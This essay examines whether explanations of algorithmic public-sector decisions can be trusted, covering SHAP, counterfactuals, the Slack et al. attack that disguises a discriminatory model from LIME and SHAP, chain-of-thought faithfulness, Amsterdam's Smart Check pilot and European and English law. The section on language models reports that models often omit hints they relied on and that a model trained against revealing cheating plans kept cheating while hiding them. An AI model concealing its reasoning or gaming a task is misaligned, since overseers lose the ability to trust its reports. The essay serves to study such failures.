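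Krishna and colleagues documented in 2022 how often these methods conflict. According to Sarpong and Commey, Krishna's team applied six methods to four tasks and compared how the methods ranked the inputs for the same prediction. The median correlation between rankings was below 0.5, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. The team also interviewed data scientists, who often encountered such disagreements in their work but had no reliable way to resolve them.

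*XALIGN* (2026) presents disagreement as useful information about the model rather than a weakness. Eva's case partly supports this view, since an analyst who sees both 30/30 and 0/50 can work out that the two inputs interact. But a claimant usually gets one letter with one explanation, and cannot know that another method would have given a different one.

Models that make the same predictions can also get different explanations from the same method, a problem that *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) investigates. Suppose the city replaces its model with one that scores claimants 45 for a move alone, 15 for irregular income alone, and still 10 for neither and 70 for both. Every decision stays the same, because only Eva's combination scores above 50. But compared with a claimant who has neither characteristic, the method now attributes 45 points to her move and 15 to her income.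 An agency that retrains its model every few months could therefore change its explanations without changing any decisions.

A more basic question is whether the recipient can learn anything reliable about the model from an explanation. In *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) frame this question mathematically. They start with all the models that could have produced the decision and ask how many the recipient can rule out after reading the explanation. They call an explanation informative if it narrows down how the model might treat other cases.

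SHAP explanations are provably uninformative for decision trees of unlimited depth, which can apply any number of tests before reaching a decision. Whatever decision and SHAP values a person receives, some tree would produce them along with any chosen set of decisions about a given list of other people. The same explanation becomes informative if the recipient knows the maximum number of tests the tree can apply.

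Counterfactuals have a similar limitation. Suppose a city tells a claimant that it would not have flagged her if her monthly income had varied by 200 euros instead of 400. She might reasonably assume that 190 euros would also be safe. But a very complex model could clear her at 200 euros and still flag her at 190 or 210.

If the city could guarantee that this was the smallest change that would work, she would know that no smaller change would have altered the decision. Günther and colleagues show that counterfactuals with this guarantee are informative even for complex models, but practical software doesn't offer it.

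These results apply even if the agency is honest and the software makes no errors. Collecting explanations from any finite number of people doesn't help either. However, the proofs concern what explanations can establish with certainty, and a real model trained on real files may behave much better than the worst case. Günther and colleagues accept that explanations can be useful for exploring data or finding bugs. They object to relying on explanations alone in high-stakes decisions, and suggest also giving recipients other information, such as a limit on the model's complexity.

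### Explanations that hide what a model uses

In 2019, Slack and colleagues showed that a dishonest developer can build a discriminatory model whose LIME and SHAP explanations both look harmless.

Slack and colleagues' method exploits the artificial records that LIME and SHAP create. Randomly altering a claimant's file can produce combinations that don't occur in real life, such as a 19-year-old with 30 years of work history. The researchers trained a classifier to recognize such records and send them to a harmless model, while a discriminatory model handled the real ones. LIME and SHAP therefore mostly described the harmless model, though it never decided a real case.

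Slack and colleagues ran one test on data about 6,172 criminal defendants in Broward County, Florida. Their discriminatory model predicted high risk for every African American defendant and low risk for everyone else. The explanations instead pointed to one or two meaningless features that the researchers had added to the data.

Researchers have since developed new attacks and ways to detect them. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) reviews the attacks, including a 2025 technique that shows auditors and the people affected different neighborhoods of artificial records. The review also covers proofs that a model's owner can hide unfairness from auditors who rely on post hoc explanations instead of inspecting the model, even when the model's predictions are public.

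*Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set* (2026) repeated the attack by Slack and colleagues to test whether measures of explanation quality could detect the false explanations. One measure, AXE, always scored the correct explanation above the false ones, while another, PGI, sometimes failed to. AXE's result is encouraging, but it doesn't guarantee success against new attacks.

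A counterfactual can mislead people even if nobody has tampered with the model. Hinns and colleagues describe a lender who tells a rejected woman that she would have received the loan with a higher income and two more years of work. That is true, but she would also have received it if the lender had recorded her as a man. The lender had said he preferred explanations with the fewest changes, yet he gave the one with two changes, which did not mention gender. An agency could also choose selectively among the many true counterfactuals in a case like CK's, where the CJEU thought a counterfactual might be sufficient.

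Hinns and colleagues then tested whether an auditor could detect this kind of selection. Using a standard census dataset, they imagined a provider that claimed to choose the explanation with the fewest changes but secretly avoided any that altered sex, relationship or marital status. An auditor with the code who checked ten cases found nothing wrong, but a check of 100 cases revealed eight in which a better explanation existed.

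Detection is much harder for an auditor who sees only the finished explanations. The researchers ran the search 100 times with every feature available and 100 times without the sensitive ones, using the same random settings for each pair of runs. In 25 of the 100 pairs, the restricted search found explanations with fewer changes on average, so the auditor could easily mistake the selective provider for the honest one.

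Hinns and colleagues recommend preventing selection rather than trying to detect it afterwards. An agency could fix its method, its random settings and its rule for choosing among counterfactuals before it sees any cases. An auditor could then rerun the procedure, but this would not reveal alternatives the agency tried and discarded before fixing the rules.

An auditor with a specific suspicion learns more from a direct test than from a general explanation. To check whether nationality affects decisions, for example, the auditor can change only the nationality in a few thousand real files and count how many decisions change. This test would miss a model that infers nationality from something else, such as the claimant's neighborhood. The attacks were demonstrated on research data and are not evidence that agencies have disguised their models, but they show that a reassuring explanation proves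 little when the agency that produced it has something to hide.

### Asking a language model for its reasons

An official can ask a large language model for the reasons behind a recommendation, but the model generates those reasons in the same way as the recommendation. Rystrøm and colleagues warn that this text does not necessarily reflect the real basis of a decision, and that its fluency can make it seem authoritative even when it is wrong.

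Many current models write out intermediate steps before they answer, which researchers call a chain of thought. If these steps produced the answer, reading them would be a good way to learn why the model gave it. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) states that for this to be the case, the information in the prompt must affect the answer through the written reasoning. If some of it affects the answer directly, the reasoning can look sensible but omit information that influenced the answer.

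A common test, in use since 2023, adds a hint to a question, such as a suggestion that a particular answer is correct. If the hint changes the model's answer, a faithful chain of thought should mention the hint. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Chen and colleagues in which reasoning models, which developers train to work through problems in writing, mentioned relying on the hint less than 20% of the time. Reasoning models are still more faithful than other language models.

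In a benefits office, the hint might be an official's note in Eva's file that she is probably cheating. A language model could read the file, recommend an investigation and give her irregular income as the reason. The office could test that explanation by deleting the note and running the model several times. If the recommendation usually disappeared, the note had influenced it and the explanation was incomplete.

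Another approach is to change the reasoning itself, for example by deleting steps or inserting an error, and see whether the answer changes. If it stays the same, the model probably did not need those steps. *Position* (2026), a paper on making language models more consistent, describes a test that changes the factors the model called decisive. If the model wrote that it recommended an investigation because of Eva's irregular income, the recommendation should change when the office gives the model the same file with a regular income. An agency can run this test without access to the model's internals, and it directly tests the reasons the agency would put in a letter.

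Results vary with the task. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) reports earlier findings that written reasoning tends to be faithful when a model needs it to reach the answer, and that models can keep writing long after reaching one. This may be a problem for routine casework, because a strong model probably doesn't need several paragraphs of reasoning to compare an income with a limit, and the paragraphs it writes may have little to do with its answer.

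The figure of less than 20% measures how often models mentioned hints that researchers had planted. A benefits file may contain nothing similar, so the figure does not mean that four out of five machine-written decision letters would be false. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) points out that even the benchmarks for judging these tests depend on particular tasks and may not generalize to others. An agency would need to test its own model on the kinds of files it handles.

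Training a model to write more acceptable reasoning can make that reasoning less reliable as an explanation of its answer. In 2025, OpenAI researchers penalized a model during training when its written reasoning revealed a plan to cheat on a task. The model learned to leave such plans out of its reasoning but continued to cheat. The researchers recommended against applying strong pressure of this kind to a model's written reasoning.

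The same could happen if a vendor penalized a model for mentioning nationality when it explains why it recommended a fraud investigation. Its explanations would no longer mention nationality, but nationality might still affect its recommendations. Officials would find the problem harder to notice, because the explanations had been their best clue.

### Looking inside the model

Interpretability researchers try to explain a model's answer from its internal activity rather than from the model's own account. In principle, this could show whether the note in Eva's file affected the recommendation, even if the written reasons did not mention it.

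Researchers have built tools that translate some of a model's internal activity into text. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind describes an interpretability team's shift toward tasks where researchers can test whether their methods work.

These tools are not yet ready to provide the reasons for a government agency's decision. A monitor that detects suspicious activity inside a model can be useful even if it misses some cases, but an explanation in a refusal letter has to be right about that particular case. The translated text would also need its own tests of faithfulness. And an agency that uses a commercial model over the internet usually cannot see the model's internal activity, so it would have to depend on the vendor for the tools as well as the model.

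### Checking the stated reasons against the law

Even a perfectly faithful explanation does not show whether the law allows the decision for the reason given. Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla built software to check this, described in *A Neuro-Symbolic Framework for Legal Accountability in Public-Sector AI* (2026). "Neuro-symbolic" means that it combines a language model, which translates legal text, with a logic program, which tests the result for contradictions.

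They applied the system to CalFresh, California's version of the federal food-assistance program. Counties must send people a notice that explains the legal basis for approving, refusing, reducing or ending their benefits. The system checks the notice in four steps:

1. It builds a fixed vocabulary of legal terms from the CalFresh regulations, such as "household" and "gross income," and merges terms that mean nearly the same thing.
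2. A language model, OpenAI's o1, translates each provision into a formal rule, which the system stores with a citation to the regulation.
3. The same language model translates the county's explanation into formal logic, and the system adds the facts of the case.
4. A logic program, called a solver, checks whether the rules, the facts, the explanation and the decision can all hold together. If they can't, it lists a small set of rules that conflict with the rest.

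In one case, San Diego County had ended a man's benefits because his gross income exceeded the limit for a household of one. The regulation became a rule that anyone with income above the limit for their household size is ineligible. The man earned $728.11 a month and received $1,950.30 in unemployment benefits, a total of $2,678.41, which was above the $2,082 limit the system used. The solver found the explanation consistent with the decision. When Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla changed the decision to "eligible" but kept the explanation, the solver reported a contradiction and identified the income rule.

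They tested the system on 50 cases from California's public register of appeal decisions, and on the same 50 cases with the outcomes reversed. They report that it classified 97.7% correctly. The errors were all in cases about student status, where accuracy was 90%.

The system was less precise in finding the relevant law. Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla measured this with the F1 score, which reaches 1 only if the system lists every relevant provision and no others. The score ranged from 0.51 for income cases to 0.83 for citizenship cases. They write that the lists consistently included the right provision. If so, a score of 0.51 means roughly two of every three provisions listed in the income cases were unnecessary. A lawyer could still use such a list as a starting point, but a claimant might find it confusing.

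The test was also fairly easy. Reversing the outcome produces explanations such as "your income is too high, so you are eligible," and most caseworkers would notice that error without software. A realistic mistake is more likely to involve the wrong limit, a missing exception or a misread fact. In the San Diego case, for example, the appeal decision gives two income limits for one person, $1,354 for an ordinary household and $2,082 for one in a special category. The man's income was above both, but for someone with $1,800 the choice of limit would decide the case. A checker that used the wrong limit could approve a bad explanation or reject a good one.

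Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla acknowledge several other limitations. Each test case depended on a single provision, while real decisions often involve several. Formal rules cannot fully capture discretion or open-ended legal standards. The language model can mistranslate the law or the notice, and the solver may find one set of conflicting rules when another would explain the contradiction equally well. They have not yet tested the system in an agency's daily work.

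The method still has a practical advantage over SHAP and counterfactuals because it does not need access to the model. A county could check its notices before sending them, and a legal aid group could check its clients' letters, whether the decision came from a learned model, a rule-based system or a caseworker.

But the checker cannot verify that the stated reason was the real one. If it treated as fact that Parent A's child was not seriously ill, it would approve the false refusal letter, because the statute allows refusal on that ground.

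## Should governments use only systems they can explain?

Since explanations produced afterwards can mislead, a government could refuse to use any system it cannot explain. This is the strictest design requirement. France, Finland and Germany have each adopted something like it, but only for decisions that software makes without an official's involvement.

### Limits in France, Finland and Germany

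In 2018, the French parliament passed a data protection law that allowed public authorities to decide individual cases by algorithm alone. Opponents challenged it before the Constitutional Council, which reviews whether laws comply with the constitution. They argued that if an algorithm learns and revises its own rules, the authority cannot know which rules it is applying.

In decision 2018-765 DC, the Conseil constitutionnel (2018) upheld the law, relying on the conditions it set for these decisions:

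- The decision must state that an algorithm produced it, and the authority must describe the algorithm's main features to the person on request.
- The person must be able to appeal to the authority, which cannot then rely on the algorithm alone.
- The algorithm may not process sensitive data, such as health or ethnic origin.

Under the first condition, an authority may not let an algorithm decide alone if disclosing how it works would reveal a protected secret. A secret fraud model like SyRI would fail this condition even if it were simple.

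The Council also held that the authority must control the algorithm, and any changes to it, well enough to explain to the person in detail and in intelligible form how the algorithm handled her case. It concluded that a decision cannot be based solely on an algorithm that can revise its own rules without the authority's control and validation. Article 47 of France's data protection act now includes the duty to control and explain the algorithm.

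This doesn't exclude all machine learning. Most learned models stop changing once training ends, and an authority that retrains its model can test and approve each new version. A fixed neural network might still be excluded because nobody could explain its decisions in detail. An amendment in the Assemblée nationale, the lower house, proposed the wording about detailed explanations to exclude such systems, and gave deep learning as an example. It is less clear whether a simple learned model qualifies. The Council described the law as covering rules and criteria that the authority defines in advance, and an authority that approves rules learned by a computer has arguably not defined them.

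A rapporteur in the upper house, the Sénat, had proposed a narrower law that would have limited software to strictly applying legal provisions to facts the authority had established and classified by other means. Parliament chose the broader version.

Finland's law is closer to the rapporteur's idea. Parliament approved it on February 23, 2023. *Automated decision-making*, a page by the Finnish pension insurer Varma, reports that the law took effect that May and gave existing systems 18 months to adapt. According to Työmarkkinatori, Finland's public employment website, section 53e of the Administrative Procedure Act lets software settle a case if nothing in it requires case-by-case consideration, or if an official has already considered the points that do. The software must follow processing rules that the authority has drawn up from the law and its own prior judgment.

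Hirvonen (2023), a legal researcher, said in a lecture that the bill covers rule-based and fully automated decisions. A learned model therefore cannot supply the rule that decides a Finnish case. The PRH, Finland's patent and registration office, bases its processing rules on legislation or settled practice, and passes any case that doesn't meet the conditions for automation to an officer.

The Finnish bill did not allow software to decide appeals, but newer legislation makes a limited exception. Finnish Customs can now automatically grant a request for review if its risk assessment shows the request is clearly justified. A customs official must still issue any refusal.

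Section 35a of Germany's federal Administrative Procedure Act, reproduced in lexmea's *Verwaltungsverfahrensgesetz*, allows fully automated decisions only if a legal provision permits them and the authority has neither discretion nor a margin of assessment. Discretion means choosing between lawful outcomes, such as whether to impose a fine. A margin of assessment is leeway in judging whether a legal standard is met, as when an examiner grades an essay.

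Section 35a has applied since January 2017. The Bundesgesetzblatt's *Gesetz für den Bürokratierückbau im Bereich des Bundesministeriums des Innern* (2026) amended other parts of the Act in July 2026 but left section 35a unchanged. Tax and social benefits have their own provisions, which allow automation unless there is a reason for an official to handle the case. Section 35a therefore doesn't govern many of the decisions that affect people most.

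| Country | When software may decide alone | What the rule leaves free |
|---|---|---|
| France | The authority controls the algorithm and can explain in detail how it treated the person | Learned models the authority has validated and can explain, probably; decision support |
| Finland | The case needs no individual judgment, or an official has supplied it, and the software follows rules set in advance | Learned models that sort cases or advise officials |
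| Germany | A legal provision permits it, and there is no discretion or margin of assessment | Any type of model, if those conditions hold; tax and social benefits; decision support |

Section 35a mostly keeps predictive models out without mentioning explanations or machine learning, because an authority that has to apply a fixed income limit has nothing to predict.

None of the three rules limits the models that may advise an official. French law does impose disclosure duties whenever an authority uses an algorithm to make or help make an individual decision, according to *Algorithmes, systèmes d'IA et services publics* (2024), a report by the Défenseur des droits, France's public rights ombudsman. But an agency can give an official a neural network's risk score without meeting the stricter test for automated decisions. Most of the controversial systems, including those for fraud detection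 and child protection, work this way.

### The argument for interpretable models

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019) that nobody should use a black box for certain high-stakes decisions if an interpretable model performs equally well. This requirement would also cover decision support.

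Rudin thinks post hoc explanations cannot solve the problem. If an explanation matched the model in every case, the agency could use the explanation as its model and discard the black box. If it matches in only 90% of cases, it is wrong about one person in ten, and that person has no way to know it is wrong.

She also points out that officials have to combine a model's output with facts it doesn't include. Suppose a judge receives a risk score and knows that the current charge is serious. If the score already reflects that, the judge may count it twice. A judge who can see the factors and their weights can avoid the mistake.

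Rudin argues that, contrary to a common assumption, an interpretable model need not be less accurate when the data has meaningful columns, such as age or number of previous convictions. She reasons that if many different models fit such data about equally well, at least one of them is probably simple, though the analyst still has to find it.

Her best-known example is a model that predicts a defendant will be arrested again within two years if the defendant is a man aged 18 to 20, is aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offenses, or has more than three prior offenses at any age. On data from Broward County, Florida, it was about as accurate as COMPAS, the secret tool in the *Loomis* case. Anyone reading the model can see that it treats young men differently from young women, which a court might not allow. Its simplicity doesn't make it fair, but a defense lawyer can see how it treats the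 defendant and object.

### How two interpretable models work

A point scorecard gives each fact a small whole number of points and adds them up. The following invented example estimates the chance that a benefit application contains a serious error.

| Fact about the application (invented) | Points |
|---|---|
| A required document is missing | +2 |
| Stated assets differ from the bank record | +2 |
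| The applicant has more than one address on file | +1 |
| An earlier application needed no corrections | −1 |

The formula 1/(1 + e^−(total − 3)) turns the total into a probability. An applicant with a missing document and two addresses has 3 points, or a 50% chance. If the second address is a clerical error, her total should be 2 points and her chance 27%. She could check this by hand with a short table that converts points to probabilities.

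Experts can choose the points, or software can fit them to past cases. The software searches for the whole numbers that best predict the outcomes, with a penalty for each extra line to keep the card short. This is harder than fitting an ordinary regression and rounding the weights at the end, but rounding might make the predictions much worse.

An explainable boosting machine, or EBM, is more flexible. A scorecard might add one point for a second address and ignore any others, while an EBM learns a whole curve showing how the score changes with each additional address. It builds these curves in small steps:

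1. It starts with the same score for everyone.
2. It takes one input, such as assets, and makes a small correction that reduces the errors in its predictions.
3. It does the same for the next input, and goes through all the inputs many times.
4. It adds up the corrections for each input, which gives one curve per input.
5. It can then add tables for a few pairs of inputs whose combined effect differs from the sum of their separate effects.

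The computer scores a new case by looking up one value on each curve and in each table and adding them. The invented model that scored Eva 70 in the fraud example would fit this form. It starts at 10, adds 10 for her recent move and 10 for her irregular income, and adds another 40 because she has both. Eva would see the 40 points for the combination on their own line, whereas SHAP had to divide them between the two facts. A real EBM usually adds up the contributions on another scale and converts the total to a probability.

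The curves are the model itself, so they cannot misdescribe it as a LIME explanation can, but they can still be hard to interpret. If two inputs overlap, such as previous applications and previous benefits, training may divide the effect between them arbitrarily. The software also usually reports each contribution relative to an average case, so the explanation still depends on the choice of comparison. However, a reader who has the curves can compare any two people directly.

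### Does interpretability cost accuracy?

Interpretable models usually perform about as well as opaque ones on the tabular data that agencies keep. In Allegheny County, for example, a random forest outperformed LASSO, an interpretable model, by only 0.3 percentage points.

Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues (2025) made a broader comparison in *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-Off*. They used 20 tabular datasets to compare seven types of model that add up separate curves, as EBMs do, with seven other common machine-learning methods. After 68,500 runs, they concluded that there was no strict trade-off between accuracy and interpretability.

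An earlier study used data closer to a welfare agency's. In *Measuring the Predictability of Life Outcomes with a Scientific Mass Collaboration* (2020), Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues gave 160 research teams thousands of facts about some 4,000 American families and asked the teams to predict outcomes such as eviction and material hardship. The best entries were only slightly better than a simple regression with four inputs, and none was very accurate. The main obstacle was probably that the data contained too little information about each family's future, which a more complex model cannot change.

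However, *Accurate Predictions on Small Data with a Tabular Foundation Model* (Hollmann, Müller and colleagues, 2025) presents TabPFN, a neural network trained on millions of artificial tables. It outperformed the best tree-based methods on benchmark datasets with up to 10,000 rows. Many city agencies have datasets of about that size, so older comparisons may no longer hold for them.

A small difference in accuracy can also affect many people. If a model handles 100,000 cases a year, one more percentage point of accuracy means 1,000 more correct results a year. But accuracy tests measure how well a model predicts the recorded outcome. If caseworkers suspected the wrong people in the past, a model that predicts their suspicions more accurately may just repeat more of their mistakes.

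### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam tried to build a welfare-screening model that was both explainable and fair. The project began in 2019, after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal had shown how much damage a government could do by wrongly accusing people of fraud.

Caseworkers in Amsterdam screen each welfare application and send suspicious ones to investigators, who can demand bank statements, summon applicants or visit their homes. More than half of these investigations find nothing wrong, according to figures from a city official in Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). The city wanted the Smart Check algorithm to take over the first screening so it could investigate fewer people and find errors in a larger share of cases. It expected to save 2.4 million euros a year and keep up to 125 people out of debt collection.

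The city chose an EBM over more opaque alternatives. The model had 15 inputs, including the applicant's assets, the number of addresses on file, and any previous applications or benefits. The designers left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid inputs that could stand in for them, such as postal codes. Applications that scored above 0.56 went to the investigations department.

A council of benefit recipients and advocates persuaded the city to drop some inputs, including age, but still opposed the project. In March 2022, the council wrote that screening everyone was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. The city's data protection officer and the consulting firm Deloitte approved the project.

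The model learned from 3,400 past investigations. Investigators had considered more than half of them worth investigating, while caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of the people they screened. City officials admitted that the label "investigation worthy" was open to interpretation.

To test the first model, the city ran it on applications from April 2021 to March 2022 and had experts recheck those it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. Lighthouse Reports, which analyzed the model with MIT Technology Review and the newspaper Trouw, published these results for the original version:

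| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, as a share of everyone in the group | 34.58% | 53.04% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of everyone in the group | 13.70% | 17.68% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those who did not need investigating | 25.86% | 43.88% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those flagged | 39.60% | 33.33% |

The model disadvantaged non-Dutch applicants on the first three measures but Dutch applicants on the last, because a flag on a Dutch applicant was more likely to be wrong. A model generally can't equalize all four measures when the groups really differ in how often their applications need investigating.

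The city chose the second measure because it wanted to spread the burden of unnecessary investigations evenly. By that measure, the model was about 30% more likely to wrongly flag non-Dutch applicants than Dutch ones, and almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one. It also wrongly flagged men 14% more often than women. The city's caseworkers, by contrast, were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals.

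To correct the model, the city changed how much each past case counted in training. Among cases worth investigating, it gave more weight to people with a Western nationality and less to those with a non-Western one, and it did the reverse among cases not worth investigating. This weakened the link in the training data between the characteristics of non-Western applicants and being worth investigating.

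The gap between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants almost disappeared, and internal tests suggested that the model identified cases 20% more accurately than caseworkers. But the correction widened the gap between full-time parents, who were already more likely to be wrongly flagged, and other applicants. The city later said that its bias analysis had not considered whether applicants had children.

In 2023, the city tried the retrained model on nearly 1,600 real applications. The model flagged more people than caseworkers had, although the aim was to flag fewer, and its flags were barely more likely to be right than theirs. The bias also returned, but in the opposite direction. Women were 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch applicants more likely than non-Dutch ones.

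Accounts differ on whether the pilot replaced human screening. Lighthouse Reports writes that the model took over the screening completely, so the city could no longer compare the model's bias with that of caseworkers. The Pulitzer Center article describes a person reviewing each application at the same time as the model. The comparison with caseworkers is therefore less certain than the finding that the model flagged too many people.

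The model probably flagged too many applications because more than half of its training cases were worth investigating, a much higher share than among the applications it later assessed. A higher threshold would have reduced the number of flags. The reversal of the bias is harder to explain, though with so few applications, some of it could have been chance.

The project team wanted about another year to improve the model, but could not say with confidence that it didn't discriminate. In late November 2023, Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official responsible for social affairs, ended the pilot. He later told the city council that he would have found it very difficult to justify a model with so much bias. The city estimated that it had spent about 500,000 euros, plus 35,000 for Deloitte.

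### What the design revealed and what it missed

The EBM let the city see exactly how each input affected the score. After the city disclosed several versions of the model, journalists could build a hypothetical applicant and see how Smart Check would treat her. A flagged applicant could in principle have learned that her number of addresses was the main reason, and corrected the number if it was wrong.

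The curves could not show the bias, however. A curve might show that a third address raises the score, but not whether non-Dutch applicants have more addresses on file, or whether those who do are more likely to have made mistakes. To find out, the city needed each applicant's nationality and the result of a fresh investigation. It could have run the same test on a black box. An agency that chooses an interpretable model therefore still has to test it for bias and keep the data the test requires.

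The curves also could not correct the training data. They accurately described a model of what past investigators had found suspicious. Whether the city should use such a model was a political question, which the council of benefit recipients had answered without seeing any curves. Elisabeth IJmker, a member of the city council, said that she and her colleagues learned of the project only in the month the pilot was due to begin.

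The project's public documentation has also become misleading. *Researchworthiness*, the city's Algorithm Register entry for Smart Check, lists the system as out of use. But as of its last update in September 2025, the entry still states that the model can judge which applications to investigate better than staff can, and that it treats most groups more equally. The city expected this before the pilot, and the entry does not mention that the pilot contradicted those expectations.

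### The case against a ban

The simplest objection to a ban is that some tasks have no good interpretable alternative. No scorecard can match faces, transcribe a hearing or find unlicensed buildings in aerial photographs, because a single pixel or sound means nothing by itself. A government that refused to use neural networks would have to do this work by hand or not at all. *Turning to artificial intelligence for better public service*, in which the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, presents its study, describes fears about AI as often exaggerated and urges a "resolutely ambitious" strategy for using it in public services.

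Rudin's proposal largely avoids this objection, because it excludes a black box only where an interpretable model performs as well. Officials can also check some outputs without knowing how the system produced them. An inspector can visit the building in the photograph, for example, but there is no similar way to check an estimate that a claimant has a 70% risk of fraud.

A ban can also preserve human decisions that are worse than the model's. When Amsterdam gave up Smart Check, it went back to screening by caseworkers, which the city's own analysis had found to be biased against women and Dutch nationals. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on the model, called this "a bit like no decision." The city had promised a report on human bias in the welfare process but postponed it several times.

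Amsterdam dropped Smart Check because of its results, not because anyone found it opaque. The case supports a requirement to test caseworkers as carefully as the models that might replace them. It is weaker evidence that explainability rules exclude better systems, because the pilot did not include a more complex model that might have performed better.

The Finnish and German approaches have a different drawback. If software may decide only where no judgment is needed, a government that wants to automate more has a reason to replace judgment with fixed rules. A benefits office might set a maximum rent instead of covering "reasonable housing costs". Everyone could then understand the decision, but someone who needs a larger flat for a wheelchair might lose money unless the rule had an exception for her. Finland reduces this danger by letting an official assess the points that need judgment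 before the software calculates the rest.

The most serious weakness of the national limits is that agencies can avoid them by keeping an official in the process. According to the Amsterdam register, Smart Check involved no automated decision-making, because one employee checked each flag, another investigated and a third made the final decision. That would have been equally true if the model had been a neural network. An agency barred from using a complex model to refuse claims may therefore still use one to choose whose bank statements an investigator reads.

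The SCHUFA ruling may close part of this gap for scores that largely determine a decision, but it may not cover a flag that only starts an investigation. For welfare checks, a Dutch expert commission has recommended a more direct solution, which is that any algorithm that helps select people for reinvestigation should be explainable. In the commission's view, this rules out complex methods such as the XGBoost model that Rotterdam used.

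Rudin also proposes a milder rule that would suit decision support. An organization that introduces a black box would have to report how accurate the interpretable alternatives are. For this to work, someone other than the vendor should check the comparison, since a vendor can easily make the simple model look bad by building it carelessly. The agency would then have to explain why the difference in accuracy justified using the black box. For child-protection screening in Allegheny County, it would have had to argue that a gain of 0.3 percentage points justified using a model that no supervisor could follow.

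## Must an official understand an algorithm to use it lawfully?

Many limits on automated decisions stop applying once an official takes part. The official is then responsible for a decision that software may have largely shaped, and an official who knows nothing about the software may do little more than sign the decision. Courts and lawmakers have begun to ask how much officials must understand, but they rarely define "understand".

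### Four things to understand

In the fraud example, Eva scored 70 because she had recently moved and had an irregular income. The caseworker who opens her file might understand:

- the model's purpose and limits, for example that it selects claims for a closer look and that a high score doesn't prove fraud;
- its reliability, such as how many flagged claims turn out to be in order, and whether that share is higher for some groups;
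- the case factors, here the move and the irregular income;
- the computation that turned those facts into a score of 70.

A caseworker who knows the model's purpose won't stop Eva's benefit because of the score alone, and one who knows its reliability can judge how much weight to give the score. The caseworker needs to see the factors in Eva's case to notice that a clerical error about the move raised her score. Knowing how the model calculates the score would rarely help with a single file, though an auditor might need to know.

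One person needn't have all this knowledge. A city can employ a statistician to measure reliability and give its caseworkers a one-page summary. It therefore matters whether a legal duty falls on the individual official or on the authority as a whole, which can divide the work.

### Can software exercise an official's power?

English law mostly answers these questions with general rules that judges developed for human decision-makers. One is that a person given a power by Parliament may not normally delegate it. The main exception comes from *Carltona v Commissioners of Works* (1943), in which a food company objected that a civil servant, not the minister, had decided to requisition its factory. The Court of Appeal held that ministers may act through the officials in their departments, because ministers answer to Parliament for what those officials do.

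Lord Sales warns against assuming that this principle extends to an automated system, or that a power to delegate to a person includes a power to delegate to software. An authority should first ask whether it may decide this way. The problem is smaller when an official actively uses the software as an aid. Parliament can also settle the matter by statute. The Social Security Act 1998 lets a computer make certain benefit decisions if an officer is responsible for its operation, and it doesn't expressly require the officer to understand the program.

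Casale (2021), in *Around the Black Box*, proposes using *Carltona* to control learned models. A court would ask whether the authority could lawfully hand over the decision, given how serious it is, how capable the model is, and how much accountability the decision-maker keeps. The judge would not have to look inside the model, which is an advantage with a tool like HART, which police in Durham used to predict reoffending and had 4.2 million decision points. But the judge would need evidence of the model's results to assess how capable it is, so the proposal still depends on reliability.

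### Discretion and relevant considerations

An official with discretion must be willing to use it. Under *British Oxygen v Minister of Technology* (1970), an authority may follow a general policy as long as it listens to anyone with something new to say. An official also may not let someone else dictate the decision. In *Lavender v Minister of Housing* (1970), the housing minister refused permission to dig for gravel because the agriculture minister objected. The court quashed the refusal because the agriculture minister had in effect made the decision.

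An official could rely on a risk score instead of a colleague. Sales suggests that this is lawful if the official can show meaningful oversight of the decision, has the authority and competence to change it, and has considered all the relevant data. For some discretionary powers, this may mean using AI only as an aid, for example to flag possible problems for an official to examine.

An official has to know what a model leaves out to depart from its score sensibly. Suppose Eva's income is irregular because she works at a plant nursery every summer, and she has always declared that income. A caseworker who knows that the model records only whether income is irregular can treat Eva's explanation as new information, but one who thinks the model includes everything may assume that the score already reflects the summer job.

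Casale doubts that the rule against dictation will apply in many cases. It applies to an official who defers mindlessly to an algorithm, but probably not to one who helped choose the model's settings or training data and still does not understand how it produces its results.

Officials must also consider the matters that a statute makes relevant and ignore those it excludes. Lord Sales thinks courts should check whether the official has considered:

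- whether the model's inputs have an explainable and justifiable link to the purpose of the decision;
- how accurately the system performs in live use;
- how much factors outside the model matter to the decision;
- how uncertain the causal link is between the inputs and the prediction.

An official could answer all of this from good documentation and test results, without following the computation. But general knowledge of the inputs may not be enough in a particular case. For example, the law might require officials to disregard a disability allowance, but a late allowance payment might cause the model to classify Eva's income as irregular. The list of inputs would look harmless, and the caseworker could discover that an excluded payment had counted against Eva only by seeing what had contributed to her score.

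### The duty to inquire

In *Secretary of State for Education v Tameside* (1976), a newly elected council wanted to keep its grammar schools and had little time to select the pupils. The education secretary thought this unreasonable, partly because teachers were threatening not to cooperate, and ordered the council to carry out its predecessor's plan for comprehensive schools. The House of Lords ruled against him because he had not found out whether the council could run a reasonably satisfactory selection without the teachers. He therefore lacked the information he needed to answer the legal question of whether the council was acting unreasonably.

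An official who acts on an unexamined risk score may be in a similar position. Huq (2026), in *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs*, argues that when AI materially influences a decision, reasonable inquiry must cover whether the system is suitable and reliable, as well as the facts of the case. For example, a model that predicts which claims contain errors may be unsuitable for deciding which claimants lied. Huq would require more or less inquiry depending on the statute and how heavily the official relies on the output. The argument concerns decisions with meaningful human involvement, which the safeguards in Article 22C of the UK GDPR do not cover.

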